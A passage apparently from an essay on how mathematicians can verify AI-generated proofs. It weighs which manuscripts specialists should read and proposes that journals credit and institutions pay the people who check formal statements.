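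The argument is strongest for results with many new definitions and few specialists, such as OpenAI's theorem on Connes's conjecture. It is weaker where a statement uses only familiar definitions, which a reader can check in minutes. If nobody plans to use one of OpenAI's manuscripts, reading it can wait. Famous problems attract plenty of attention, but readers still have to choose what to read. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Since a checked proof already exists, they can read Masullo's mainly for its ideas.

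AI-written explanations may let each specialist read more, but there could also be fewer specialists. People learn to judge proofs partly by struggling to write their own, and Klowden and Tao already see many students turning to AI almost immediately for their coursework. Kallel and El Louadi recommend that journals name whoever checks a formal statement, and that institutions pay for the work if they can. These measures would give specialists a reason to do the checking, which is currently nobody's job, but training more specialists would take years.
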